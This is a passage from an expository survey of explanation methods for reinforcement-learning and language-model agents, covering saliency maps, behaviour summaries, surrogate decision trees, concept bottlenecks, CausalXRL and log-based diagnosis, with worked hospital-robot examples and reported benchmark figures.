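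The first test used Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. But Atrey and colleagues found that the brightness depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient in some positions and more salient in others, and moving the ball and paddle to match did not restore the pattern.

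In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues reset the score, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. All four changes reduced the agent's reward to some degree, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its original pattern. Correlations between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The saliency maps correctly indicated that the score mattered to this agent, which a person would probably not have guessed, but they could not show how the agent used the score or which changes would reduce its reward the most.

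The last claim was that the Amidar agent watches nearby enemies to avoid them. Across 1,000 frames, one of the five enemies tended weakly to be more salient when it was closer, with a correlation of −0.28. When Atrey and colleagues moved that enemy themselves, the correlation was −0.03, and it was also close to zero for the other enemies.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are an exploratory tool and cannot explain behaviour without other evidence. Their experiments covered two games and one type of agent, which had no memory, so they don't directly refute what Greydanus and colleagues said about their own Breakout agent. But the objection applies beyond these experiments, because a map shows the effect of blurring pixels, while "the agent aims at tunnels" is a claim about what would happen on screens that nobody has blurred or seen.

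More recent papers accept much of this criticism. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier uses of saliency maps for such agents as mainly exploratory, and tries to use the maps to measure how attention patterns develop. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) offers an Atari emulator with fully known workings as a ground truth for testing explanation methods. It notes that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only for hint pixels they had inserted themselves.

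### Behaviour summaries

Saliency maps deal with one frame at a time, and a person who wants to know what an agent is generally like would have to watch thousands of them. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed an algorithm that selects a few clips instead. It needs the agent's Q-values, which estimate the total future reward after each possible action, and a simulator in which to run the agent. The importance of a state is

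$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

the difference between the best and worst things the agent could do there. The idea of state importance goes back to Clouse (1996), according to Saulières. As the agent runs, the algorithm keeps a list of the most important states so far. When a new state scores higher than the lowest on the list, the algorithm swaps them and saves the steps before and after the new one as a clip.

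This invented example has room for two clips. In each state, the hospital robot can drive straight on, turn or wait.

| State | Drive on | Turn | Wait | $I(s)$ | Best minus second-best |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Top of a staircase | −80 | 20 | 19 | 100 | 1 |
| Trolley across the corridor | −10 | 14 | 22 | 32 | 8 |
| Junction (straight on is the short corridor, a turn leads to the long one) | 30 | 32 | 25 | 7 | 2 |

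The summary shows the robot turning away from the stairs and waiting for the trolley. A viewer would learn that it avoids serious accidents. The robot's expected reward is almost the same for either route at the junction, so the clips leave out its choice of the long corridor, even though that choice puzzles the nurses.

The preprint *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses a variant of the score from Huber and colleagues, which subtracts the second-best value instead of the worst. In the example, this variant would select the junction clip instead of the staircase clip, where turning and waiting are about equally good.

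The choice of score also complicates transfer to new environments, even though the formula needs no knowledge of the task. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes that importance depends on which actions an environment allows. If engineers gave the robot a self-destruct button worth −1,000 in every state, that button would always set the minimum, and the formula would pick the states with the highest expected reward.

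Summaries can make an agent look better than it is even without such a button. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that in Pac-Man, the states with the largest differences in Q-values showed the agent at its best. The scores are also the agent's own estimates. If the robot never learned that oxygen tubes on the floor are dangerous, it will estimate about the same reward for driving over one as for stopping, and the algorithm will rate the state as unimportant.

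Amir and Amir also tested a version that favours variety. It compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one if the new state is more important. This keeps the summary from showing several clips of nearly the same situation. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, point out that when a user has to choose between agents, a separate summary of each one may not show where they differ, so they build summaries around states in which the agents disagree.

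### Ranking whole trajectories

A clip can show an important moment without showing where it led. In December 2025, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, extended the importance score to complete runs. They multiply the classic difference in Q-values by a second factor $R(s,a)$, and average the result over the trajectory $\tau$:

$$I_\tau = \frac{1}{|\tau|} \sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} \Big[\max_{a'} Q(s,a') - \min_{a'} Q(s,a')\Big] \, R(s,a).$$

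They tried several versions of the factor, including one based on how decisive the policy was. The version that performed best, V-Goal, was meant to measure how close a state was to the goal by dividing its estimated value by that of the final state, $|V(s)/V(s_{\text{final}})|$.

The program ranks the recorded trajectories and chooses the one with the best outcome. At each state on that path, it forbids the action the agent took and lets the agent choose another and continue from there. If all these alternatives turn out worse, the user has an answer to "why this path and not another?"

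Clifford and colleagues tested this on trajectories from throughout training, which included good and bad runs. In Lunar Lander, the top five trajectories under V-Goal earned an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps, while the top five under the classic score earned 117 and ran to the 1,000-step limit. The difference was tiny in Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed arm up to a target height (68.8 steps against 70.0). The alternatives to the best V-Goal trajectory in each environment did worse than it on the main measure, while some alternatives to the classic score's choice did better than that choice.

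These results show that V-Goal finds successful runs, but engineers could find those by sorting the runs by reward. Successful runs may also not be the ones that most need explaining, since an auditor would usually rather see the crashes. The comparison of alternatives, like the causal models of Madumal and colleagues, shows that an action was a good idea but not why the agent chose it.

The V-Goal formula may also mean different things in different environments. In Acrobot, the agent loses a point at each step, so accurate values are negative and move towards zero as the arm nears its target. The absolute ratio would then be largest far from the goal, which is the opposite of what it is supposed to measure. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less informative about a fully trained agent, whose runs are nearly all alike. This is a significant restriction because most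 agents that people would deploy are fully trained.

### Surrogate decision trees

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the state and ends in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, an algorithm that fits such a tree to a trained neural network. It works as follows:

1. Run the network in the environment and record the states and its actions.
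2. Draw a training sample from the record, with more weight on states where a mistake would be costly.
3. Fit a decision tree to the sample.
4. Run the tree in the environment, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.
5. Add these to the record and repeat from step 2, then keep the tree that performs best.

Step 4 matters because the tree's mistakes lead it to states that the network would never have visited. The weight in step 2, $V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$, is the same quantity that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips if the agent always takes its highest-valued action. If the hospital robot visited the three states in the table equally often, VIPER would sample the staircase about 14 times as often as the junction. A tree of limited size would therefore tend to make its mistakes at the junction rather than at the staircase.

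Bastani and colleagues wanted a policy that performs well and that a computer can check for safety, so the weighting makes sense. They measured the trees by reward. On Atari Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, VIPER needed a tree with 31 nodes to draw level with the opponent, 127 to reach 20 and 769 to play perfectly. Their tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

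A surrogate policy can have high fidelity to the agent and earn little reward, or the reverse. Bastani and colleagues prove this with a small example in which one policy agrees with the network in all but one state and earns nothing, while another disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the maximum. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports similar cases in practice. In the game Road Runner, a tree outscored the agent it imitated but chose the same action only 54.7% of the time. In Ms Pac-Man, a different surrogate agreed with its agent 82.9% of the time but played badly.

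For someone who wants to explain the original agent, agreement is the relevant measure, and keeping a tree short can reduce it. Suppose the hospital robot has come to the junction 1,000 times:

| Situation | Times | Robot's choice |
|---|---:|---|
| Crowded, battery normal | 400 | Long corridor |
| Crowded, battery low | 100 | Short corridor |
| Clear, floor dull | 450 | Short corridor |
| Clear, floor polished | 50 | Long corridor |

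The best tree with a single question checks whether the short corridor is crowded. It matches 850 of the 1,000 choices, a fidelity of 85%. A tree with two further questions, about the battery and the floor, matches all of them. The short tree is easier to read and seems sensible, but it is wrong on all 50 trips where the corridor is clear and the floor is polished. It would mislead anyone investigating those trips, despite its respectable overall fidelity.

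A decision tree for a real agent can need far more than three questions. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports trees with about 1,800 internal nodes at a depth of 15 questions and 4,200 at a depth of 20. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a person can always trace which rules in a deep VIPER tree led to an action, but cannot work through the whole calculation unaided.

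Limiting a tree's size may also reduce its performance. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) capped its trees at a size of 1,024, and its tree for the running robot scored 5,023, compared with the network's 8,898. On Swimmer, another simulated robot, the tree matched the network, so the loss seems to depend on the task. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) aimed from the start for a tree only seven questions deep. It monitored the tree's agreement with the network but judged the tree mainly on whether it could maintain balance.

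However, a larger surrogate isn't always more faithful. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) fitted a 199-node tree to an agent that reconfigures an electricity grid. The tree matched the agent's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, while a forest of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes in total matched it in only 63.3%. This is probably because the training examples were random samples from the agent's action probabilities, and the forest averaged over the inconsistent ones.

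Proving that a surrogate is safe does not prove that the agent is safe. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node decision tree from a neural network trained to play a simplified Pong, and the tree played perfectly in 50 test games. A program that searches for logical counterexamples then found that the paddle could oscillate and miss when the ball started near the edge of the screen, a fault the original network did not have. They repaired the tree and proved that it would never lose, but the proof does not apply to the network. If engineers deploy the tree instead of the network, the proof covers the deployed agent and the tree explains its decisions exactly.

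#### Names for the inputs

Each question in a tree has to refer to some feature of the input. The Pong network took images, but Bastani and colleagues report that its tree received seven numbers, although the features they list add up to eight: the ball's position and velocity, in two dimensions each, and the paddle's position, velocity, acceleration and jerk.

Someone had to choose these quantities for Pong and extract them from the screen, and another game would need a different list. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies* notes that recent methods assume access to a neural network that finds the objects in game images. This automates the extraction, but people still have to decide what the objects mean.

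The list also limits what the tree can reveal. If the Pong agent had relied on hint pixels, a tree limited to the ball and paddle could not have tested for them. At best, it would have approximated the agent's choices using ball and paddle quantities, and the result would have looked like an ordinary strategy.

Even a small decision tree explains little if its features are unnamed. In a user study for *ReShap* (2026), the questions about a tree gave inputs such as "Feature 2 = 6909.615", so a participant could follow the tree to the correct action without learning anything about the game. By contrast, the trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies* most often split on the distance to the nearest target, which an engineer can compare with what the agents were supposed to do.

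### Automated rationale generation

Text generators can get their vocabulary from people who have done the task. For *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) recorded 12 people explaining their moves in Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. They turned the 225 explanations into a set of rules for producing sentences, and trained a neural network on sentences produced by those rules. On three maps, the network's text matched the correct rule 69% to 80% of the time, compared with at most 20% for always using the most common rule.

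This accuracy measures whether a sentence suits the situation. The rules came from human players, so a network could score 100% even if its sentences had no connection to an agent's reasons.

*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) replaced the artificial sentences with more than 2,000 spoken explanations collected from 60 players. The game paused for ten seconds after each move so that the player could explain it. The network's encoder reads the board as a sequence of symbols, together with the frog's position, latest action and remaining lives. Its decoder then produces the explanation word by word.

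The architecture transfers to any agent whose states and actions engineers can write as a sequence of symbols, however the agent learned. The training corpus is specific to Frogger because it links the game's symbols to words such as "log" and "truck". A hospital robot would need new recordings, which may be harder to collect. Ehsan and colleagues note that their interface depends on a game with separate moves and natural pauses, and that they don't know how much data a larger environment would require.

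Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that a rationale need not reveal how the agent made its decision. In the first of their two user studies, the network explained moves made by human players, so the ratings could not have measured fidelity to an agent.

The second study compared two versions of the generator. One received only a 7-by-7 window around the frog, about as much as a learning agent needed to play well, and the other received the whole board. When asked which version gave them more confidence in the agent, 48 participants chose the whole-board version and 15 chose the other. The whole-board version's explanations seemed to show more foresight, but they could mention a log outside the agent's window, which could not have affected its move.

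Standard learning algorithms also don't play Frogger the way people do, as the 2017 paper points out. Human reasons are least likely to fit an agent when it behaves unlike a human, which is when people have questions about its behaviour.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) fits a decision tree to the agent as a surrogate, extracts a description of the agent's behaviour from the tree, and has a language model put it into words. This bases the text on the agent's actual choices and removes the need for a corpus of players' spoken reasons. But the text can be no more faithful to the agent than the tree is, and the language model must still be given the meaning of the tree's features.

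### Where the meaning comes from

None of these methods requires a model of how the environment works, but all of them rely on human knowledge of it. Trees and rationales already contain this knowledge in their feature names and the players' words. Saliency maps and summaries need a person to interpret the output, for example by deciding that a bright patch is a tunnel or that a clip shows caution.

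Because heat maps and clips are computed from the agent's policy and behaviour, they take little work to produce in a new environment, but mistakes are also harder to catch. Colleagues can dispute a causal graph that an engineer has drawn, whereas two people can draw different conclusions from the same heat map without writing them down.

As a remedy, Atrey and colleagues suggest writing each interpretation in a fixed form: a set of concepts is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. The computation supports only the first part, and a person still has to name the concepts. For the hospital robot, an engineer might write that the floor of the short corridor is salient, so the robot has learned to treat reflections as obstacles, which results in it taking the long corridor. She can test this by covering the floor with a dull mat and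 sending the robot out again. If it still takes the long corridor, she needs another explanation.

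## Moving an explanation method to a new environment

Suppose the company that makes the hospital robot starts selling it to warehouses, and the staff there also want to know why it takes the routes it does. Copying the explanation program takes a minute, but the engineer may have to redo up to five other things:

- the vocabulary, meaning the names of whatever matters in a warehouse (pallets, forklifts, loading bays) and the code that detects each of them
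- the causal structure, if the method uses a graph or plan library that describes the hospital
- labelled examples, such as recordings of people giving reasons for their moves
- access to a simulator, if the method has to run the agent in situations that rarely come up in normal operation
- validation, because a fidelity score from the hospital is only evidence about the hospital

The table shows which of the first four each method needs. It assumes that the type of agent stays the same.

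| Method | Vocabulary | Causal structure | Labelled examples | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-desire-intention log | New beliefs, goals and plans | New plan conditions | None | Not needed |
| Action influence model | New variables | New hand-drawn graph | None | Needed, or a record of training |
| Reward decomposition | New reward types | None | None | Needed for retraining |
| Perturbation saliency | None | None | None | Not needed |
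| Behaviour summary | None | None | None | Needed, or recorded runs |
| Surrogate tree | New list of features | None | None (the agent's choices serve as labels) | Needed |
| Rationale generation | New symbols for the state | None | New recordings of people | A version that people can operate |

Every explanation method needs to be validated again in a new environment. The action influence model, for example, predicted the agent's actions far better in StarCraft II than in BipedalWalker, and an engineer who had tested it only in StarCraft II would have had no warning of the drop in accuracy.

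### Replacing only the predicates

Moving Hayes and Shah's 2017 method to a new environment mainly requires writing a new list of predicates, the yes-or-no tests it uses to describe states. When a user asks, "When do you take the long corridor?", the program collects the states in which the robot does so. It then looks for a short combination of predicates that is true in those states and false in the others.

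The quality of the answer depends heavily on that list. For the robot's 1,000 visits to the junction, predicates for a crowded corridor, a low battery and a polished floor let the program answer, "When the short corridor is crowded and my battery is not low, or when it is clear and its floor is polished." This covers all 450 trips through the long corridor and no others. Without the predicate for a polished floor, the program cannot distinguish the 50 long-corridor trips on which the short corridor was clear and polished from the 450 short-corridor trips on which it was clear and dull. Its answer must either leave out the 50 or wrongly include the 450.

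A predicate may also need new code even when its name stays the same. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "left of" in three Atari games. In Kangaroo, the player is left of a ladder only if it is also on the same platform. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the player can be left of a diver at any depth. In Skiing, "left of" means left of the midpoint between two flags. If an engineer copied the Seaquest test into Kangaroo, the program would report that the player was left of a ladder on a different platform. The explanation would still read well, so a user would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

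### Concept bottleneck agents

An agent explained with Hayes and Shah's predicates does not normally use them to choose its actions. A concept bottleneck agent has to use its vocabulary, because its policy consists of two functions in sequence:

$$\pi(s) = f(g(s)).$$

Here $g$ converts the state into named concepts, and $f$ chooses an action from those concepts alone. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the idea to relations between objects. Their agents process a game screen in three stages:

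1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position, size and colour.
2. Hand-written functions calculate relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A decision tree chooses an action from these values. Delfosse and colleagues first train a small neural network to do this, then extract the tree from it with VIPER.

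Most of the functions in the second stage are general enough to use in many games, so moving the method to a new game mainly involves choosing which functions to keep. For instance, Delfosse and colleagues kept an object's orientation only in Skiing and Seaquest. They dropped colour in all nine games they tested, but they note that it would be necessary in Ms Pac-Man to distinguish vulnerable ghosts from dangerous ones.

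An engineer could skip this choice and give the agent everything, but training would take longer. Agents trained for an average of 12 hours 27 minutes per game without human guidance and 7 hours 35 minutes with it. In Kangaroo, which has many objects, training took 21 hours 21 minutes without guidance and 6 hours 1 minute with it.

#### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The named relations revealed a fault in Pong that researchers had missed. Delfosse and colleagues read the tree of an unguided agent and found that it relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay, so the vertical positions of that paddle and the ball were 99.6% correlated. The agent could therefore play well by copying its opponent.

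Researchers hid the opponent's paddle but let the opponent keep playing. The scores of the concept bottleneck agents and of ordinary deep networks both fell to the level of random play. Heat maps for the deep networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested a sensible strategy, but a viewer could not tell from them that the agent would fail when the opponent's paddle was hidden.

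Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training the agent again. The agent then learned to play both the normal game and the version with the hidden paddle.

The Pong tree of Bastani and colleagues, which is a surrogate, had no feature for the opponent's paddle, so it could not have revealed this fault. Leaving a concept out of a surrogate's vocabulary hides the agent's use of it without preventing that use, whereas a bottleneck agent cannot directly use a concept missing from its vocabulary.

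An agent must be built with this design from the start. The object extractor in these experiments also read positions from the game's memory, which a hospital or warehouse doesn't have. Delfosse and colleagues simulated a less reliable extractor that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels. Only the Kangaroo agent did noticeably worse, although this test used neural networks in place of the trees. They also acknowledge that a list of objects cannot represent the walls of a maze, so a robot that navigates corridors would need other concepts as well.

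### CausalXRL

A concept bottleneck shows which quantities an agent used, but not what they affect. The action influence model shows these effects, but it needed experts to draw a causal graph. CausalXRL, the method of Zhang and colleagues, learns the graph from recordings of a trained agent, so engineers can use the method without retraining the agent.

Their main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which two teams gather resources, build barracks and produce several types of soldier. The board has 16 by 16 cells with 27 numbers each, which makes 6,912 numbers in total. Experts chose a much shorter list of features, such as the number of barracks on each team. CausalXRL then proceeds as follows:

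1. Replay the agent's games and record the features whenever any of them changes.
2. For each pair of features $j$ and $i$, fit a model $f$ that predicts the next change in $i$ from $j$ and the remaining features $x$.
3. At each recorded moment, calculate how much the prediction changes when only $j$ changes:

$$\tau_{ji} = f(j=1,\,x) - f(j=0,\,x).$$

4. Draw an arrow from $j$ to $i$ if at least 97.5% of these differences are on the same side of zero.

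For numerical features, 0 stands for the average value and 1 for one standard deviation above it. The models are Bayesian additive regression trees, which sum the predictions of many small trees and estimate how uncertain the total is.

The resulting global graph summarises all the recorded games. CausalXRL can also reuse the models to draw a local graph for one moment, with a number on each arrow showing the size of the effect. In one such graph, more blue barracks led to more blue ranged soldiers, which led to fewer red heavy soldiers. Zhang and colleagues interpreted this as the agent's strategy, and a ranged soldier from the new barracks later destroyed a heavy one.

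The calculation holds the other features constant so that coincidence is not mistaken for causation. For example, two kinds of soldier may both become more common late in a game even if neither affects the other, so Zhang and colleagues included elapsed time as a feature. The arrows are reliable only if the list contains every relevant feature, so a missing feature can also produce a false cause. If the hospital robot's features included the time of day but not the state of the floor, and cleaners polished the floor every evening, CausalXRL might draw an arrow from evening to the long corridor.

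#### Computing time and fidelity

Earlier methods for learning the graph test whether two variables are still related when others are held constant. In the worst case, their work grows as $n^{k+2}$, where $n$ is the number of features and $k$ is the largest number of neighbours any feature has in the true graph. CausalXRL tests each pair once, so the number of tests grows as $n^2$. If $k$ is 3, doubling the number of features multiplies the earlier methods' worst-case work by 32 and the number of CausalXRL's tests by 4. Each CausalXRL test also takes longer with more features, so the total time may grow faster than $n^2$.

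Zhang and colleagues measured fidelity by using the local graphs to predict the agent's action. They compared CausalXRL with a linear model and a decision tree that predicted the action directly. They also timed CausalXRL against PC and FCI, two earlier graph-learning methods.

| Environment | Features | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL | Time to learn graph (PC / FCI / CausalXRL) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
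| CartPole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 1.7 / 0.8 / 0.1 s |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 12.6 / 5.1 / 0.3 s |
| PongDuel (two players) | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 23.2 / 8.7 / 0.5 s |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 20.9 / 7.4 / 0.5 s |

CausalXRL did best in three of the four environments, and its lead over the tree was largest in MicroRTS-Lite. This is a better result than the action influence model achieved against a tree that imitated the agent. However, CausalXRL combines several regression models, each made of many trees, to make its predictions, so some of its advantage may come from a more powerful predictor rather than the causal graph.

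The test also covered only cases where the graph had at least one arrow pointing to the action, so it shows how accurate the explanations are when CausalXRL finds a cause, but not how often it finds none. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many cases they excluded.

The saving in computing time makes little difference at this scale, since even the slowest earlier method took only 23 seconds. It would matter more with dozens of features. Zhang and colleagues say that hundreds of features would still be difficult to analyse and display.

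Some arrows also depend on how strict the test is. When Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold from 90% to 95% in one MicroRTS graph, five arrows disappeared, including the one from red barracks to red heavy soldiers. Barracks produce heavy soldiers in the game, so the stricter test missed a real cause. At 99%, three more arrows disappeared. Two of them linked blue heavy and blue ranged soldiers in a loop, which Zhang and colleagues had interpreted as a trade-off in what the agent produced.

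#### The expert study and the expert vocabulary

Zhang and colleagues also tested CausalXRL with eight experienced players of strategy games. The players predicted what would happen next in a game, sometimes with a local causal graph and sometimes with SHAP scores and access to earlier states. They got eight of eight predictions right with the graphs and four of eight without them. This is encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and too small for statistical comparisons. One player initially read the loop between heavy and ranged soldiers as a contradiction and needed the experimenter's help, so even a correct graph may need some explanation.

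CausalXRL does not remove experts from the process, because they still choose the features. Zhang and colleagues set out a procedure for this. Experts first watch a varied sample of the agent's games and propose features independently. They then discuss disagreements while looking at the same clips, and vote. The score of a feature $j$ is the share of votes in its favour, weighted by each expert's confidence:

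$$S_j = \frac{\sum_i c_{ij} v_{ij}}{\sum_i c_{ij}}.$$

Here $v_{ij}$ is 1 if expert $i$ accepts the feature and 0 otherwise, and $c_{ij}$ is the expert's confidence. If three warehouse workers vote on "forklift nearby" with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and only the last rejects it, the score is $1.5/2.0 = 0.75$. The feature is accepted if the threshold is below 0.75. Engineers then write code to extract each accepted feature and check the code against experts' labels for new situations. In a warehouse this work could easily take days, while learning a graph of 14 features takes half a second.

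### Vocabularies proposed by language and vision models

Several groups have tried to save experts' time by using language models, or vision-language models, which also accept images. They have automated different parts of the work, including labelling examples, defining predicates and choosing features.

#### Labelling examples

A concept bottleneck agent learns concepts, such as whether a door is open, from screens labeled with the correct value of each concept. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of labels needed. It trains several concept predictors and requests labels mainly for screens on which they disagree. It also collects new screens as the agent improves, because a skilled agent reaches situations that an unskilled one never reaches.

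Ye and colleagues' agents earned nearly the maximum reward in five environments using 300 to 5,000 labelled screens per environment, whereas an earlier method used 1 to 15 million. The games' own software provided the labels, simulating a human annotator who makes almost no mistakes, so the saving might be smaller with real people.

They then used GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, to provide the labels:

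| Environment | Labels, earlier method | Labels, LICORICE | GPT-4o's labelling error | Share of maximum reward with GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PixelCartPole | 4 million | 500 | 0.24 (mean squared error) | Under 25% |
| DoorKey | 4 million | 300 | 30% | 83% |
| DynamicObstacles | 1 million | 300 | 13% | 88% |
| Boxing | 15 million | 3,000 | 82% | Under 25% |
| Pong | 10 million | 5,000 | 87% | Under 25% |

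GPT-4o did reasonably well on two simple grid worlds but failed where concepts had hundreds of possible values or depended on movement between frames. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they may only reduce the problem seen in DoorKey, where the agent earned 83% of the maximum reward even though it got 31% of its concepts wrong. An engineer who looked only at the reward might conclude that the vocabulary was sound, while users received explanations that described an open door as closed.

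#### Defining predicates

Shindo and colleagues used language models to write the code for predicates such as "left of the ladder". In a version of Kangaroo without enemies, agents that used this code unchanged scored 1,112 with GPT-4o's definitions and 910 with Claude 4 Sonnet's, compared with 3,683 for predicates written by experts. Shindo and colleagues then used the code as a starting point and let each predicate's meaning change during training. The scores rose to 3,540 and 3,625, nearly matching the expert-written predicates.

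Results in the full game were more mixed. In Kangaroo, the agent that started from Claude's definitions earned the highest score but reached the game's goal only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 times for the agent with expert predicates. In Seaquest, the agent with expert predicates had the highest score but never completed the goal, while an agent with learned predicates averaged 1.05 completions.

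Letting the predicates' meanings change helps the agent but can mislead the reader. Shindo and colleagues found that performance improved as the predicates moved away from the language model's definitions. Some of the changes were sensible adjustments to the game, but in other cases "left of the ladder" became true for a ladder on a different platform. An explanation that uses the phrase would be faithful to the agent's calculation, but a reader who took the words in their normal sense would misunderstand it. People still had to list the predicates and provide software to detect the objects.

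#### Choosing the features

iTRACE, the method in *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025), automates more of the process. An engineer supplies a basic description of the environment and some sample images. GPT-4o proposes the features that matter, such as the position of the next gate in Skiing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes code to extract them. The researchers query each model 50 times and keep the most common answer, then train a small neural network to extract the features more quickly. The agent learns a decision tree that uses these features.

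This approach removed all human labelling in three environments, and the agents performed almost as well as ordinary deep networks. The small network usually agreed with the extraction code on more than 95% of yes-or-no feature values. But a model wrote that code, so the network is scored as correct when it reproduces a mistake in the code. Repeating the query 50 times doesn't solve this, since a model can make the same mistake every time. The researchers still adapted some of the code by hand, and they did not test whether people understood the explanations.

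Other researchers have questioned whether to start from a fixed list of concepts. *CDE* (2025) uses the outlines of objects as concepts, because these need no new definitions in each environment, and treats the output of vision-language models as unreliable training data. However, an outline without a name tells a user less. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), which covers image classifiers rather than agents, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues argue that fixed lists restrict what researchers can discover. They instead have a model describe each image freely and train the classifier on the description. If engineers adapted this to the hospital robot, the captions could mention a polished floor that nobody had thought to list, but only if the captioning model included it.

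### When a transferable method saves work

Whether a general method is worth building depends on how many environments an engineer expects to use it in. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a domain-specific method takes 40 hours of work for each environment, while a transferable one takes 120 hours to build and another 10 hours for each environment. For $n$ environments, the costs are equal when

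$$40n = 120 + 10n,$$

which gives $n = 4$. Both methods then cost 160 hours, and the transferable one is cheaper from the fifth environment on.

This assumes that the explanations are equally accurate. If the transferable method makes more errors, and finding and correcting them takes 15 hours per environment, the equation becomes

$$40n = 120 + 25n,$$

and the break-even point rises to $n = 8$.

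| Environments | Domain-specific | Transferable | Transferable, with extra errors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 40 hours | 130 hours | 145 hours |
| 4 | 160 hours | 160 hours | 220 hours |
| 8 | 320 hours | 200 hours | 320 hours |
| 12 | 480 hours | 240 hours | 420 hours |

The break-even point depends heavily on the time lost to errors. At 25 hours per environment, it would be 24 environments, and at 30 hours the transferable method would never break even. A company therefore needs to estimate this time before it invests in a general method, which means validating the method in at least one environment other than the one it was built for. The calculation counts only errors that somebody finds. If the warehouse robot's explanations wrongly blame crowding and nobody checks, the transferable method looks 15 hours better than it is.

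## Explaining language-model agents from their execution records

Explaining language-model agents requires less of this rework because they act mostly through text. The software that runs such an agent usually logs each request, message, tool call and result in order. An engineer can therefore write one program to read the logs of both an agent that rebooks flights and one that searches the web for opening hours. She can also give the logs to another language model, which can usually interpret words such as "refund" and "departure" without code written to detect them.

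### A common record format

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* converts the logs of several agent frameworks into chronological lists of components, each with a role (such as system, user, assistant or tool) and its content as text. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) describe a program that diagnoses failed runs and needs only a new log converter for each framework. They applied it without other code changes to 1,022 records from MAST, a collection of runs by multi-agent systems, and obtained a diagnosis for every one. MAST has no reference labels for the step at which each run failed, so the result shows that the program transfers but not that its diagnoses were correct.

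A shared format does not supply the rules of each task. Suppose an airline forbids booking changes within 24 hours of departure. An agent looks up a booking, calls the rebooking tool with valid details, receives a confirmation and informs the passenger. If the rule is not in the agent's instructions or the tool's replies, someone reading the record cannot tell a forbidden change from a permitted one. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) recreates this problem in a simulated customer-support desk, where the refund tool pays out even if the agent has skipped the required eligibility check, as a real payment system would.

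Records can also lack facts about the world. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts looked for the errors in failed runs, many of which involved web browsing. They sometimes had to visit the websites to find out whether a page lacked the information or the agent had overlooked it.

Researchers also disagree on how much one entry in a record should cover. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* treats a tool call and its result as one component, whereas others count them as two. Barke and colleagues studied records from Flash, a system that diagnoses faults in cloud services, and from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The Flash records had a median of 3 steps with about 8 substeps each, while the τ-bench records had a median of 36 steps. A random guess at the faulty step would be right about a third of the time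 in a typical Flash record and 3% of the time in a typical τ-bench record, so accuracy figures for the two are not comparable.

### Six general rubrics

Chaduvula and colleagues tested whether one set of criteria could diagnose agents on two different benchmarks. They wrote six general rubrics:

- intent alignment: the agent's actions fit the goal and the requirements of the task
- plan adherence: the agent keeps to a coherent plan
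- tool correctness: it calls tools with valid parameters
- tool-choice accuracy: it picks a suitable tool for each part of the task
- state consistency: its picture of the situation stays coherent from step to step
- error recovery: it notices failures and recovers from them

GPT-5 checked each run against every rubric and flagged violations. Its input included the record of the run but not whether the run had succeeded, so it could not use the outcome to decide where to look for faults.

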